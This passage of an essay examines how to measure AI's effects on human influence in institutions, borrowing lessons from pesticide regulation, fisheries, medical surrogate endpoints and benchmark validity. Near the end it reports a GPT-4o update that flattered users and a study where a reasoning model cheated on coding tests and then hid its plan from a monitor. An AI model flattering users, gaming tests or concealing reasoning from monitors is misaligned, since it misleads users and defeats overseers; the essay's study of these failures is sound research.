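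The entity in an endpoint for this harm has to be an institution. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes institutions as loops in which citizens send in votes, comments and appeals, officials turn these into decisions, and citizens respond. The loop can break while the institution keeps running. For example, someone could use AI to write thousands of plausible comments on a proposed regulation, and the agency's staff would no longer have time for the genuine ones. Each comment might be harmless, and every citizen might still think clearly and act freely. The damage would show only in how much the genuine comments affected the agency's rules.

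### Why AI use is a poor guide to influence

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a mayor who lets software time the traffic lights at each junction has lost little if she can still decide to give buses priority and the lights change accordingly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

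People can also lose influence that no AI gains. When AI-written comments swamp an agency, citizens lose their say, but the AI that wrote them doesn't decide anything. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that disruption by AI can be enough to make people lose control. An assessor who tracked only the share of decisions made by AI would therefore raise a false alarm about the mayor and miss the harm at the agency.

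Kulveit and colleagues list how helpful augmentation differs from harmful displacement as an open research question, but most of the metrics they propose don't distinguish the two.

### Corporate decisions and AI spending

For the economy, their list includes labour's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. Recent surveys cover the use of AI in corporate decisions, but not the fraction it primarily makes. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers surveyed for the software company SAS said AI agents played some part in their organisation's decisions. The consultancy Deloitte found in 2026 that 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. Yet IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* describes a survey in which agent use was only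 5% in strategy and corporate finance, where many major decisions are made.

These figures differ so much because they answer different questions. "Some part" could mean sorting invoices, and support could mean a summary that an executive ignored. To produce the proposed metric, an assessor would have to list a company's major decisions for a year and reconstruct who made each one. Even then, the assessor might not be able to tell whether a board that adopted an AI's plan to close a factory had examined it thoroughly or merely signed it.

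In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by RAND, a US policy research organisation, RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks fall under AI's authority. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes something similar for software operations and warns that reviewers may come to approve decisions without working through them.

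As with trust, an override rate means little unless the assessor knows how reliable the AI is. In the SAS survey, the most common reason for overriding an AI was that it hadn't explained its answer well enough. Respondents gave this reason more than twice as often as they said the answer was wrong. A developer could lower the override rate by making explanations more persuasive without improving the decisions. A more informative test would be to mix known bad recommendations with the real ones and count how many of the bad ones managers stop. A manager with four seconds per decision clearly can't use the power to override, though long deadlines and low workloads wouldn't prove that managers use it.

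Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring the scale of unsupervised AI spending. The consultancy EY found in 2026 that 16% of people had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months, and that 10% had used agents to buy products. These figures count people, not the money spent. A bigger problem is that "unsupervised" covers different cases. Someone whose agent reorders washing powder each month has set the purpose and can cancel the order. If a chain of agents trading with one another spends the same sum, it may not serve any purpose that a person chose. An assessor would learn more by recording, for each large category of spending, whether a person set its purpose and limit and could stop it.

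### Culture and legislation

The main cultural metric is the proportion of widely consumed content created mostly by people. The 9% estimate for US news articles is a start, although it counts articles regardless of how many people read them. The metric can understate human influence, as when a novelist uses AI to draft a book whose ideas are all her own, or overstate it, as when a songwriter writes every note unaided but chooses them to please a recommendation algorithm. Kulveit and colleagues expect more work to be shaped like the songwriter's as AI becomes part of the audience. People could then still make most of what others watch and read while having less say in how culture develops.

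They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped artists produce more elaborate work and distribute it more widely, yet these cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Counting works would show the revival but not the marginality. An assessor could get closer to measuring influence by taking a sample of widely adopted ideas, slogans or styles and tracing where each began and who decided to spread it, though this would be painstaking.

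For the state, Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. This measures neither AI use nor human influence. Assessors could easily measure complexity from published statutes, in many countries going back decades. But laws were complicated long before AI, a long law can be clearer than a short one, and a citizen with a good AI assistant may understand more of either. Assessors could test understanding more directly by giving adults a real rule and asking them to work out whether it applies to them, first without AI and then with it.

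### Democratic mechanisms

The last metric, the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes, is about influence itself and has the longest data series. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* draws on a dataset that covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, with more than 600 attributes of democracy and contributions from over 4,200 scholars and other experts.

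These data would help an assessor notice a cancelled election or a captured court. They may be less useful for detecting the kind of decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which elections continue and politicians formally make the decisions, but AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft the laws and interpret them afterwards. An expert could correctly rate such elections as free and fair. Similarly, the forecasting platform Metaculus has one index on how fast society takes up AI and another on threats to democracy in the United States, and an assessor would need evidence that changes in the first caused changes in the second.

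*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by the gradual disempowerment argument, is an attempt to gather indicators of AI's influence across the economy, culture and society. Such monitoring is useful as a measure of exposure, because assessors can look for lost human influence in the institutions that use AI heavily.

### Who could change the outcome?

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to measure decision-making power itself. They report that no widely accepted metrics exist and take their own from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing on it. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones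 are, and who is in them.

For example, in a council of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten coalitions, but only one consists entirely of people. If the council instead abolishes those two seats, every coalition is human, but two people are enough to decide, so fewer people share the power. An assessor would have to look at both the composition and the size of the coalitions to detect both changes.

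The two changes correspond to two of the three pathways that Moon and Boudreaux describe, AI gaining decision-making power and people losing their roles. The third is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach the people who decide. Suppose the council keeps its five human members, but an AI cuts a list of 40 sites for new housing to three. Humans still cast every vote, but they can no longer choose the other 37 sites and may never hear of them. To detect this, an assessor would need a record of the rejected sites and evidence of whether members could have brought one back.

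The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a human dictator or an AI, so its composition still matters. Formal power can also differ from actual influence, because five people who always follow an AI's advice still hold all five votes. Moon and Boudreaux recommend evaluations that cover AI's influence on outcomes as well as its place in coalitions, and RAND was still developing such "agency audits" in June 2026.

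In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of risk from AI applications. They offer these indicators as illustrations of a method. Anyone who applied them to human influence would still have to name the institution and attribute at stake, then show that the indicators track them.

### The case against the gradual scenario

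Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose their influence so quietly, and argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driving force and the public as onlookers. In their account, feedback only makes matters worse. Jedlička expects some feedback to counteract the loss of influence, as people who lose jobs or status organise against AI. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the people now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

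Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. A "global and permanent" loss of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues consider possible, would require these different systems to fail in similar ways.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They think competition would punish a country that held back, and that an AI-powered security service could stop unrest before it became effective. Neither claim has much evidence yet. The critics' historical examples are also inconclusive, since Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His own alternative isn't reassuring, because it includes serious social conflict.

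Another objection is that societies will adapt to AI as they adapted to the printing press. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions have only years to adjust to AI, whereas they had decades to adjust to earlier technologies. Chin and colleagues add that people were losing control long before AI. Companies already lobbied governments, and officials already ignored voters.

An assessor can pick an endpoint without first choosing a side. The critics' case is a reason to assess countries separately and to choose an attribute that can rise as well as fall. A new law that gives tenants a hearing before a person should count as much as an agency's decision to abolish one.

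### An illustrative endpoint for influence

Suppose the entity is the elected councils of a country's large cities, and the attribute is how far their decisions change when residents change their minds. The endpoint applies whether a councillor, a clerk or an AI drafts the decisions. If councils use AI for everything and still follow residents' views, the assessor would record no loss.

To measure how responsive councils are to residents, the assessor would survey random samples of residents every year, asking the same questions about concrete decisions such as parking charges or building heights, and then track what the councils did over the next two or three years. In a hypothetical first decade, support rises by at least ten points for 40 proposals and falls by at least ten points for another 40. Councils adopt 24 of the first group (60%) and 8 of the second (20%), and the gap of 40 points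 is a simple measure of responsiveness. In the next decade, councils again adopt 32 of 80 proposals, but residents' opinions hardly affect which ones. They adopt 17 of the 40 that gained support and 15 of the 40 that lost it, so the gap falls to 5 points.

With so few proposals, the margin of error on each gap is about 20 points. The assessor could detect a collapse like this one but would need many more cities or decisions to detect a gradual decline. An average could also hide councils that listen only to homeowners, so the survey would have to be large enough to compare groups.

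The most serious difficulty is that institutions can shape the opinions they appear to follow. If a council used a persuasive AI to win residents over before each vote, its decisions would match their opinions almost perfectly. To help detect this, the assessor could survey residents in 200 districts and give the results to councillors in a randomly chosen half. If decisions followed opinion more closely in those districts, councillors must have been responding to what residents thought. The survey should also ask an open question about what residents want, since an AI that controls the agenda could keep their preferred option off both the agenda and the questionnaire.

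Responsiveness to public opinion would be the wrong attribute to measure for some institutions. A court, for example, should not convict someone because the public has turned against them. For courts, the assessor could instead ask whether judgments change when the relevant evidence or law changes.

Surveys over ten years may also detect a loss of human influence too late, especially if Kulveit and colleagues are right that it could become irreversible. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires people who still have the expertise. Councils could run this check as a drill in which councillors order a change in how an AI system allocates public housing, such as giving more priority to disabled applicants. The assessor would record whether the allocations changed, how long it took, and whether staff could have made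 the allocations without the supplier's help. A council that failed the drill would be unable to act on its residents' wishes even if it wanted to, though one that passed could still ignore them.

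## How far a measurement can stand in for the value

The housing drill measures whether councillors can change what an AI system does. An assessor who cares about residents' influence has to argue from that ability to the influence residents have. Nearly every measurement endpoint needs an argument like this. Ecologists have relied on such arguments for decades, and with pesticides they have been able to check them afterwards in fields and streams.

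### From the beaker to the stream

To decide how much of a pesticide a stream can safely carry, European regulators start with laboratory tests on a few standard species, such as the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They then assume that animals in a stream respond much as they do in a beaker, that untested species aren't far more sensitive than tested ones, and that harm to individuals is a fair guide to harm to populations. Because none of this is exactly true, they add a safety factor. In the simplest assessment of short-term toxicity, they divide the LC50, the concentration that kills half the test animals, by 100. More elaborate studies, such as experiments in artificial ponds, can replace that figure. They call the result the regulatory acceptable concentration and treat it as safe.

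Lauper, Anthamatten and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Underestimation of Pesticide Burden for Invertebrates under Field Conditions*, put caged gammarids (small shrimp-like crustaceans) in a Swiss stream and measured pesticides in the water every 20 minutes for six weeks. They used laboratory rates of uptake and elimination to predict how much of three fungicides the animals would contain. The animals contained 1.9 to 31 times as much as predicted, with the largest gaps after rain. Contaminated leaves and sediment explained only a small part of the difference. The gammarids also seemed to eliminate the chemicals more slowly than they do in the laboratory.

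Wild animals also face several stresses at once. Shahid, Siddique and Liess (2024), in *Predicting the Combined Effects of Multiple Stressors and Stress Adaptation*, exposed gammarids from 12 German streams to the insecticide clothianidin, a fungicide and warmer water. Animals from agricultural streams tolerated clothianidin alone about twice as well as animals from clean streams, presumably because they had adapted to pesticides. Under the combined stress, the amount of clothianidin needed to immobilise half the animals was about a quarter of what a standard additive model predicted for those from agricultural streams, and a little over a third for those from clean streams. A test of clothianidin alone would have shown the agricultural animals' tolerance, but not that the combined stress affected them more than predicted, by a wider margin than it did the animals from clean streams.

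*Daphnia* is a poor guide to the effects of neonicotinoids, the group of insecticides that includes clothianidin, because it is unusually insensitive to them. Regulators know this, and for about 20 years they have required tests of insecticides on other species, such as midge larvae. They can't choose extra tests to cover a difference in sensitivity that nobody has noticed, and the safety factor is partly a guess about how large such differences might be.

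The step from individuals to populations is less obvious. Forbes, Salice and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for predicting impacts on ecosystem services*, point out that changes in survival or breeding don't produce proportional changes in population size, because the size of the population also affects how individuals fare. If a pesticide kills half the newly hatched fish in a stream with food for only a tenth of them, the survivors face less competition, and the number of adults may hardly change. But if females of a slow-breeding species leave an average of 1.02 daughters each, a 5% fall in breeding success, which a laboratory test could easily miss, reduces the average to 0.97, and the population starts to shrink.

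Forbes and colleagues want assessors to use simulation models for this step, such as one that follows individual fish as they feed, grow and breed. Such a model at least makes the reasoning explicit, but building one takes much more information than a toxicity test provides. Cheap, fast tests on cells and genes are widening the gap, because their results are even further from anything people want to protect.

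### The honey bee as a stand-in for other bees

Farmers often coat seeds with neonicotinoids, and the growing plant takes up the chemical and carries some of it into its pollen and nectar. Pisa, Amaral-Rogers and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of neonicotinoids and fipronil on non-target invertebrates*, found that researchers had studied the honey bee more than any other invertebrate the chemicals weren't meant to kill. It pollinates important crops and is easy to work with. They found little or no information on the great majority of other invertebrates.

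Even the honey bee data are hard to interpret. Reported lethal doses of the neonicotinoid imidacloprid range from about 4 to 490 nanograms per bee, and can vary widely among bees from a single colony. The number of honey bees in a country is also a poor indicator of harm, because it depends partly on beekeepers' effort, which increases when bees are worth more.

A honey bee colony has thousands of workers and can replace some of those it loses, whereas a solitary bee builds and stocks her nest alone, so her breeding ends if she dies. Species also differ in which chemical threatens them most. Pisa and colleagues cite calculations based on realistic residues in pollen, in which imidacloprid posed the greatest risk to bumblebees and a related chemical, thiamethoxam, posed the greatest risk to honey bees. An assessor who ranked the two chemicals by their risk to honey bees would get the order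 wrong for bumblebees.

In a Swedish experiment published in 2015, Rundlöf and colleagues compared how insecticide-coated seed affected honey bees and other bees. They studied eight fields of oilseed rape grown from seed coated with clothianidin and a second insecticide, and eight grown from seed without either. Near the treated fields there were fewer wild bees, bumblebee colonies grew less, and solitary mason bees built no brood cells. The researchers found no significant effect on honey bee colonies. If they had measured only honey bees, they would have missed the effects on the other bees.

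A larger field study of clothianidin on oilseed rape found no harm to honey bees, bumblebees or mason bees. Critics replied that differences between sites and too few replicates could have hidden small effects. The two studies leave the size of the harm to wild bees uncertain, but neither supports relying on honey bees alone. A limit on honey bee losses, such as the one European regulators use, protects other bees only if they are no more vulnerable than honey bees.

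### Harm below the official limits in German streams

Liess, Liebmann and colleagues tested the limits for water on a much larger scale in *Pesticides are the dominant stressors for vulnerable insects in lowland streams* (2021). They monitored 101 sites on small German streams in 2018 and 2019. Routine monitoring tends to miss the bursts of pesticide that follow rain, so they added samplers that switched on when the water rose by more than five centimetres. At 81% of agricultural sites, at least one pesticide exceeded its acceptable concentration at some point.

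Exceedances show that the streams contained more pesticide than regulators intended, but not whether the limits themselves are safe. To assess that, Liess and colleagues used an index called SPEAR, which is based on the share of invertebrates that are vulnerable to pesticides. A species counts as vulnerable if it is sensitive to toxic chemicals, breeds slowly, is slow to recolonise a stream and lives in the water during the spraying season. The researchers divided each pesticide's concentration by its LC50, took the highest typical value at each site, and plotted SPEAR against it.

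In *The “Kleingewässer-Monitoring” (KgM)*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Weisner (2022) reports that regulators would have to divide the LC50 by about 2,000, not 100, to protect 95% of streams. Even if every pesticide stayed within its existing limit, 14% of agricultural stream sections would suffer unacceptable effects. Lowering the limits by a factor of 5.3 would protect 95% of streams, and a factor of 40.2 would protect 99%. In *Pesticides threaten vulnerable invertebrates in streams*, a summary for general readers, Liess and Schreiner attribute the range of 5 to 40 to differences between compounds, but in the thesis the factor depends on the share of streams to be protected.

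The study acknowledges a complication with these factors. Regulators set each limit as if the pesticide were alone in the water, but the average sample taken after rain contained 31 pesticides. Part of each limit's apparent weakness is therefore due to the other pesticides in the water.

Total invertebrate biomass and the number of species barely responded to pesticides, probably because tolerant species replaced vulnerable ones. An assessor using either as a measurement endpoint could have reported that the streams were healthy.

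### The reply from the pesticide industry

Schriever, Jene and colleagues (2025), in *The European regulatory system for plant protection products*, reject the conclusion that the system fails to protect wildlife. They work for BASF, Syngenta, Bayer and a German industry association. They accept that biodiversity is declining but attribute this mainly to changes in land use, the exploitation of natural resources and climate change. They cite a stream in a German nature reserve surrounded by forest, where insect abundance fell by more than 80% over 42 years without pesticides.

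Critics of the stream study mainly object that its results may be confounded by other pollution. Liess and colleagues reported small wastewater plants at 11 sites. Other researchers from the same project looked for traces of wastewater, such as artificial sweeteners and caffeine, at 44 sites and classed 32 as affected or probably affected. They also found that chemicals in road runoff dominated the toxic effects in their tests. If wastewater or runoff harmed the insects, stricter pesticide limits would not bring them back. Nor would stricter limits prevent farmyard spills or illegal use, which pesticide authorisation doesn't cover.

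Schriever and colleagues also dispute how often pesticides exceeded the limits. Of the 20 pesticides with the most exceedances, 15 exceeded their limits in fewer than 6% of samples. Thiacloprid had by far the highest rate, at 34.4%. For several pesticides, including thiacloprid, the study used stricter limits than those in force when regulators authorised the products. Regulators also design their predictions of exposure to cover 90% of situations, so occasional higher concentrations are expected. Schriever and colleagues say that safety factors cover the differences between tested and untested species, and that comparisons with field studies of earthworms and experiments in artificial ponds have confirmed this. Testing many more species would also require more laboratory animals.

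They warn that restricting pesticides could cause harm elsewhere. If European farms produced less food, Europe would import more, and other countries would farm more land. They would prefer more hedgerows and flower strips, better wastewater treatment, and targeted measures such as planted strips beside streams.

Some of this is convincing. Nobody recorded which farmers had sprayed what near the streams, so the study can't show that the pesticides came from fields treated according to the rules. The argument about exceedances is weaker, because insects are exposed to all the pesticides in a stream, and many samples could exceed at least one limit even if each pesticide rarely exceeded its own. If 15 pesticides each exceeded their limits in 3% of samples, independently of one another, 37% of samples would contain at least one exceedance.

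Liess and colleagues did measure other pollutants that could confound their result. By their estimate, pesticides at peak exposure were on average 91 times as toxic to invertebrates as urban pollutants, and sites with wastewater plants were no more toxic than others. But they had no measured LC50 for 57% of the urban pollutants and estimated it from chemical structure. The road-runoff result has a similar weakness, since it comes from tests on cells, which give only indirect evidence about insect populations. Spycher, Kalf and colleagues (2024), in *Linking chemical surface water monitoring and pesticide regulation in selected European countries*, add that the German project chose its sites to limit wastewater and urban pollution, though two of them had worked on that project. Schriever and colleagues are wrong to claim that the study offers no insight into the shape of the streams, since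 it identified poor stream structure as one of the main stressors.

A reanalysis has since narrowed the dispute. In *Robustness of pesticide and other environmental stressors as key drivers*, Nguyen, Schreiner and Schäfer returned to the data after Moore and Rathjens questioned whether anyone could reproduce the result. Although Schreiner and Schäfer had helped write the original paper, the team had to ask its main authors about undocumented steps, including which variables had gone into the model. Pesticide toxicity explained 36% of the variation in SPEAR with all the water samples, and 27% without those taken after the invertebrates were collected. It remained among the most consistent predictors in every kind of model they tried, but no single stressor dominated, and in one version phosphorus mattered more.

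*Is Agricultural Pesticide Pressure of Prime Relevance*, a poster by Hommen, Claßen and colleagues funded by the industry association, reports a much lower figure. It analysed the whole invertebrate community without first sorting species by vulnerability, and found that pesticides explained a non-significant 1.3% of the variation between agricultural sites. But even the best eight factors together explained only 12%, so most of the variation had no known cause. The two figures also measure different things, because SPEAR gives weight to the species that pesticides are most likely to harm. It is therefore a good measure of pesticide damage but poor evidence that pesticides matter more than any other factor.

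"Dominant" was therefore too strong, and the factors of 5.3 and 40.2 are rough. But the evidence still suggests that the most vulnerable species decline at concentrations regulators consider safe. Discovering this took about 100 sites and special samplers, and it came decades after regulators began relying on the tests.

### Why catch rates hid the loss of the northern cod

In July 1992, the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador because the stock had collapsed. During the 1980s, fisheries scientists had relied heavily on the catch rates of offshore trawlers. In a 1999 paper, Rose and Kulka described how these rates had gone up as the cod declined. Relying on catch rates seems sound, since a trawler should catch less per hour when there are fewer fish, but the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals and the crews knew how to find them.

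Fisheries scientists often describe the relationship with this formula:

U = qN^β

In the equation U = qN^β, U is the catch rate, N is the number of fish, q is a constant, and β sets how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. If β is 0.25, a 90% fall in the stock reduces the catch rate by only 44%. The closer β is to zero, the later a decline in the stock shows up in the catch rate. For a time, the catch rate for northern cod rose as the stock fell.

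Better evidence was available. Research ships trawled at randomly chosen places instead of following the fish, and their catches gave lower estimates of the cod stock than commercial catch rates did. Inshore fishers, who had to wait for the cod to come to them, complained of poor catches. An assessor who tested doctors' unaided skill only among those who volunteered to work without AI would be making the same mistake as one who relied on commercial catch rates, because the volunteers would probably be the doctors who had kept their skill.

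### When a surrogate is good enough

Medical researchers also use surrogate endpoints, because a trial that waits for deaths can take years. One of their worst experiences involved heart attack survivors. Those with frequent premature heartbeats were more likely to die, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so many doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing premature heartbeats, a surrogate measure, reduced deaths. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomly assigned those whose premature beats the drugs suppressed to a drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, although the drugs had improved the surrogate, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo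 (3.5%).

In 1989, the year the investigators stopped this part of the trial, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published formal criteria in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. He wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to serve as a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Statisticians usually state his criteria as four conditions:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
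- The treatment affects the true endpoint.
- The surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
- Once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

The last condition can be written as follows, where T is the true endpoint, S the surrogate and Z the treatment:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The heartbeat measurement in CAST did not meet this condition. Judging by their heartbeats, the patients on the drugs should have done better than the others, but they did worse. The drugs must therefore have affected survival in another way, probably by sometimes causing dangerous heart rhythms.

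For AI, the treatment might be the choice of assistant, the surrogate might be a benchmark score, and the true endpoint might be how well people later judge things for themselves. The last condition would then mean that any two assistants with the same score have the same effect on their users, however they got the score. That condition is hard for HumanAgencyBench or ratings of conversations to meet. For example, an assistant could score well by asking a guiding question every time, even if users learned to ignore the questions.

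The condition is also hard to prove. A researcher has to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once the surrogate is accounted for, and a small study will often miss a real one. A surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for the next. So in 2000, Buyse and other statisticians proposed pooling many trials to check whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the true endpoint. AI researchers could do the same by randomly assigning people to a dozen assistants with different scores.

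### Two moderate correlations in a row

For harms to society, a benchmark is two steps away from the endpoint. Suppose that, across a large set of assistants, a benchmark score has a correlation of 0.6 with an outcome for users, such as how well they later work alone, and that this outcome has a correlation of 0.6 with a social one, such as how reliably their profession catches its own mistakes. These two correlations are not enough to show that assistants with higher scores are better for the profession.

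The two correlations don't support that conclusion. If r₁ is the correlation between the benchmark and the user outcome, and r₂ the correlation between the user outcome and the social one, the correlation between the benchmark and the social outcome must lie in this range:

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If both correlations are 0.6, the first part is 0.36. Each bracket is 0.64, so the square root of their product is also 0.64. The correlation between the benchmark and the social outcome can therefore lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

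A negative value is possible because part of the benchmark score may reflect qualities that are unrelated to the user outcome but harmful to society. For example, the assistants with the highest scores might all give nearly the same answers. Their users could work well individually but share the same blind spots, so nobody in the profession would notice certain mistakes. Multiplying the correlations to get 0.36 is correct only if the benchmark has no connection with the social outcome except through the user outcome, which is close to what Prentice's last condition requires.

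Stronger correlations narrow the range. If both were 0.8, it would be 0.28 to 1. When the two are equal, each must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the third correlation is positive. These limits apply only if all three things are measured across the same assistants. If one correlation comes from assistants and the other from a survey of hospitals, the formula gives no limits.

### From model behaviour to users and society

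A correlation also means little if the benchmark lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Wallach and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) that AI researchers often jump from a broad idea, such as fairness or reasoning, straight to a test. Social scientists start with the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by the word, and settle on an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. They then design the measuring instrument and apply it to get results.

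The systematized concept serves much the same purpose as an assessment endpoint, since both give people something definite to argue about before anyone sees a score. An endpoint also specifies the entity, so the assessor must say whether a claim is about a model, its users or a society.

Wallach and colleagues then ask whether the results support the interpretations people give them. They break validity into several aspects. Some of these appear below, with questions about an illustrative benchmark that measures how well an assistant supports its users' independent judgement.

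| Aspect of validity | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the test questions cover the whole concept, including what happens after months of use? |
| Convergent | Do assistants that score well also do well on other tests of the same concept? |
| Discriminant | Does the score reflect support for judgement, or just general ability? |
| Predictive | Do people who use higher-scoring assistants later judge better without them? |
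| Consequential | What changes once developers and buyers act on the scores? |

Discriminant validity is often the weak point in the first link, from the test to the model's behaviour. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a more capable model.

A measure of a model's behaviour can stand in for effects on users only if it has predictive validity, meaning that the behaviour predicts those effects. Agreement between an AI judge and human raters can't establish this. A researcher would have to follow the users, just as ecologists had to sample the streams.

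At the last link, from users to society, an assessor has to reason from individuals to populations, as ecologists do. A trial that gives an assistant to some doctors in a hospital may show how those doctors change, but it can't show what happens when all of them use it and no one works differently. An assessor would have to compare whole hospitals, and would need a separate argument that the attribute measured, such as the number of mistakes colleagues catch, is a property of the hospital and not just an average of its doctors.

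### What happens once developers aim at the score

A benchmark can pass all these checks and then lose its value because people use it. The mildest cause is selection. Suppose again that a score has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome that matters and both follow bell curves. A buyer who picks an assistant two standard deviations above average on the score should expect it to be only 1.2 standard deviations above average on the outcome. Among the top tenth of assistants by score, the correlation falls to about 0.3, so the benchmark is least useful for comparing the models people are most likely to choose.

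Developers can also select among their own models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about two standard errors above the true value.

Training puts much more pressure on a measurement than selection does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect of this pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model, a program that scores answers, in place of human judgement so that they could check the true score at any point. They trained smaller models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score well on the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

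When they optimised by generating several answers and keeping the best, the gold score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward models. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Better answers and a higher proxy score go together at first, but later the easiest way left to raise the proxy score is to exploit its mistakes. This may be why Sharma and colleagues saw little change when they used a preference model to choose among up to 32 answers, which is mild optimisation compared with a full training run.

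On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well on standard evaluations, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on the release measured flattery.

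Training can spoil a safety measurement in the same way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that sometimes passed coding tests by exploiting flaws in them, and often wrote down its plan to do so. A second model, acting as a monitor, could catch the cheating by reading this reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it still cheated but no longer wrote about it, so the monitor's readings improved but no longer reflected the model's behaviour.

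Assessors should ask how developers have used a measurement before accepting it as evidence. A test that developers never train on is better evidence than one they train on, but if a company discards every version that fails a hidden test, it is still selecting for whatever passes. Outcomes in people, such as how well users work alone after a year, are harder to optimize for because a developer can't repeat a year-long study for each new version.

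## Combining measurements into one index

An assessor who has followed doctors, patients and city councils for several years will have a dozen measurements, some of which have risen and others fallen. A minister deciding whether to act will want to know whether things are getting better or worse overall. River biologists are asked the same kind of question, and many answer it with an index, a single number calculated from several measurements.

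An index lets officials rank hundreds of streams and spend a limited budget on the worst. It can also detect damage with many causes. Karr and Chu (1997), in *Biological Monitoring*, point out that limits based on testing one chemical at a time miss the effects of mixtures, straightened channels, water withdrawals and introduced species, while the animals in a stream respond to all of these. They also think biologists should be able to explain their results to citizens and politicians, and a single number is easier to explain than twelve separate ones.

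### Adding up the fish in a stream

The biologist James Karr published the index of biotic integrity in 1981 for small, warm streams in Illinois and Indiana. The index combined 12 measurements, called metrics, from a sample of fish, as Simon and Lyons describe in *Application of the Index of Biotic Integrity to Evaluate Water Resource Integrity*. Some metrics were counts, such as the number of species that can't tolerate degraded water. Others were proportions, such as the share of fish that were top predators or the share that had diseases or deformities.

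The biologist compares each metric with the value expected in a similar stream with little human influence. A metric scores 5 if it is close to that value, 1 if it is far from it, and 3 if in between. The index is the sum of the scores and ranges from 12 to 60. The expected number of species rises with the size of the stream and varies by region. Karr and Chu write that a healthy stretch of a small stream might have 30 fish species in the Midwest but only 6 in western Washington State.

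EPA (2001) calls anything measurable about a living system an attribute, and calls an attribute a metric only if data show that it changes with human influence. Biologists check this by plotting the attribute against a measure of human influence, such as the share of the surrounding land covered by roads and roofs. An attribute can look sensible and still fail. In *Defining and measuring river health*, Karr (1999) reports that six of ten standard metrics used in Oregon failed such a test.

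With tested metrics, the index can clearly separate streams by how much people have disturbed them. In one example Karr and Chu give, nearly pristine streams in Grand Teton National Park scored 44 out of 45. Streams with light recreation nearby scored 41, and those with heavy recreation scored 28. Streams in the town of Jackson scored 21, and urban streams in Seattle scored 9.

### Multiplying vigour, organisation and resilience

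Robert Costanza, an ecological economist, wanted a measure of health that would apply to any complex living system, including an economy. Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, gives the formula he first proposed in 1992:

H = V × O × R

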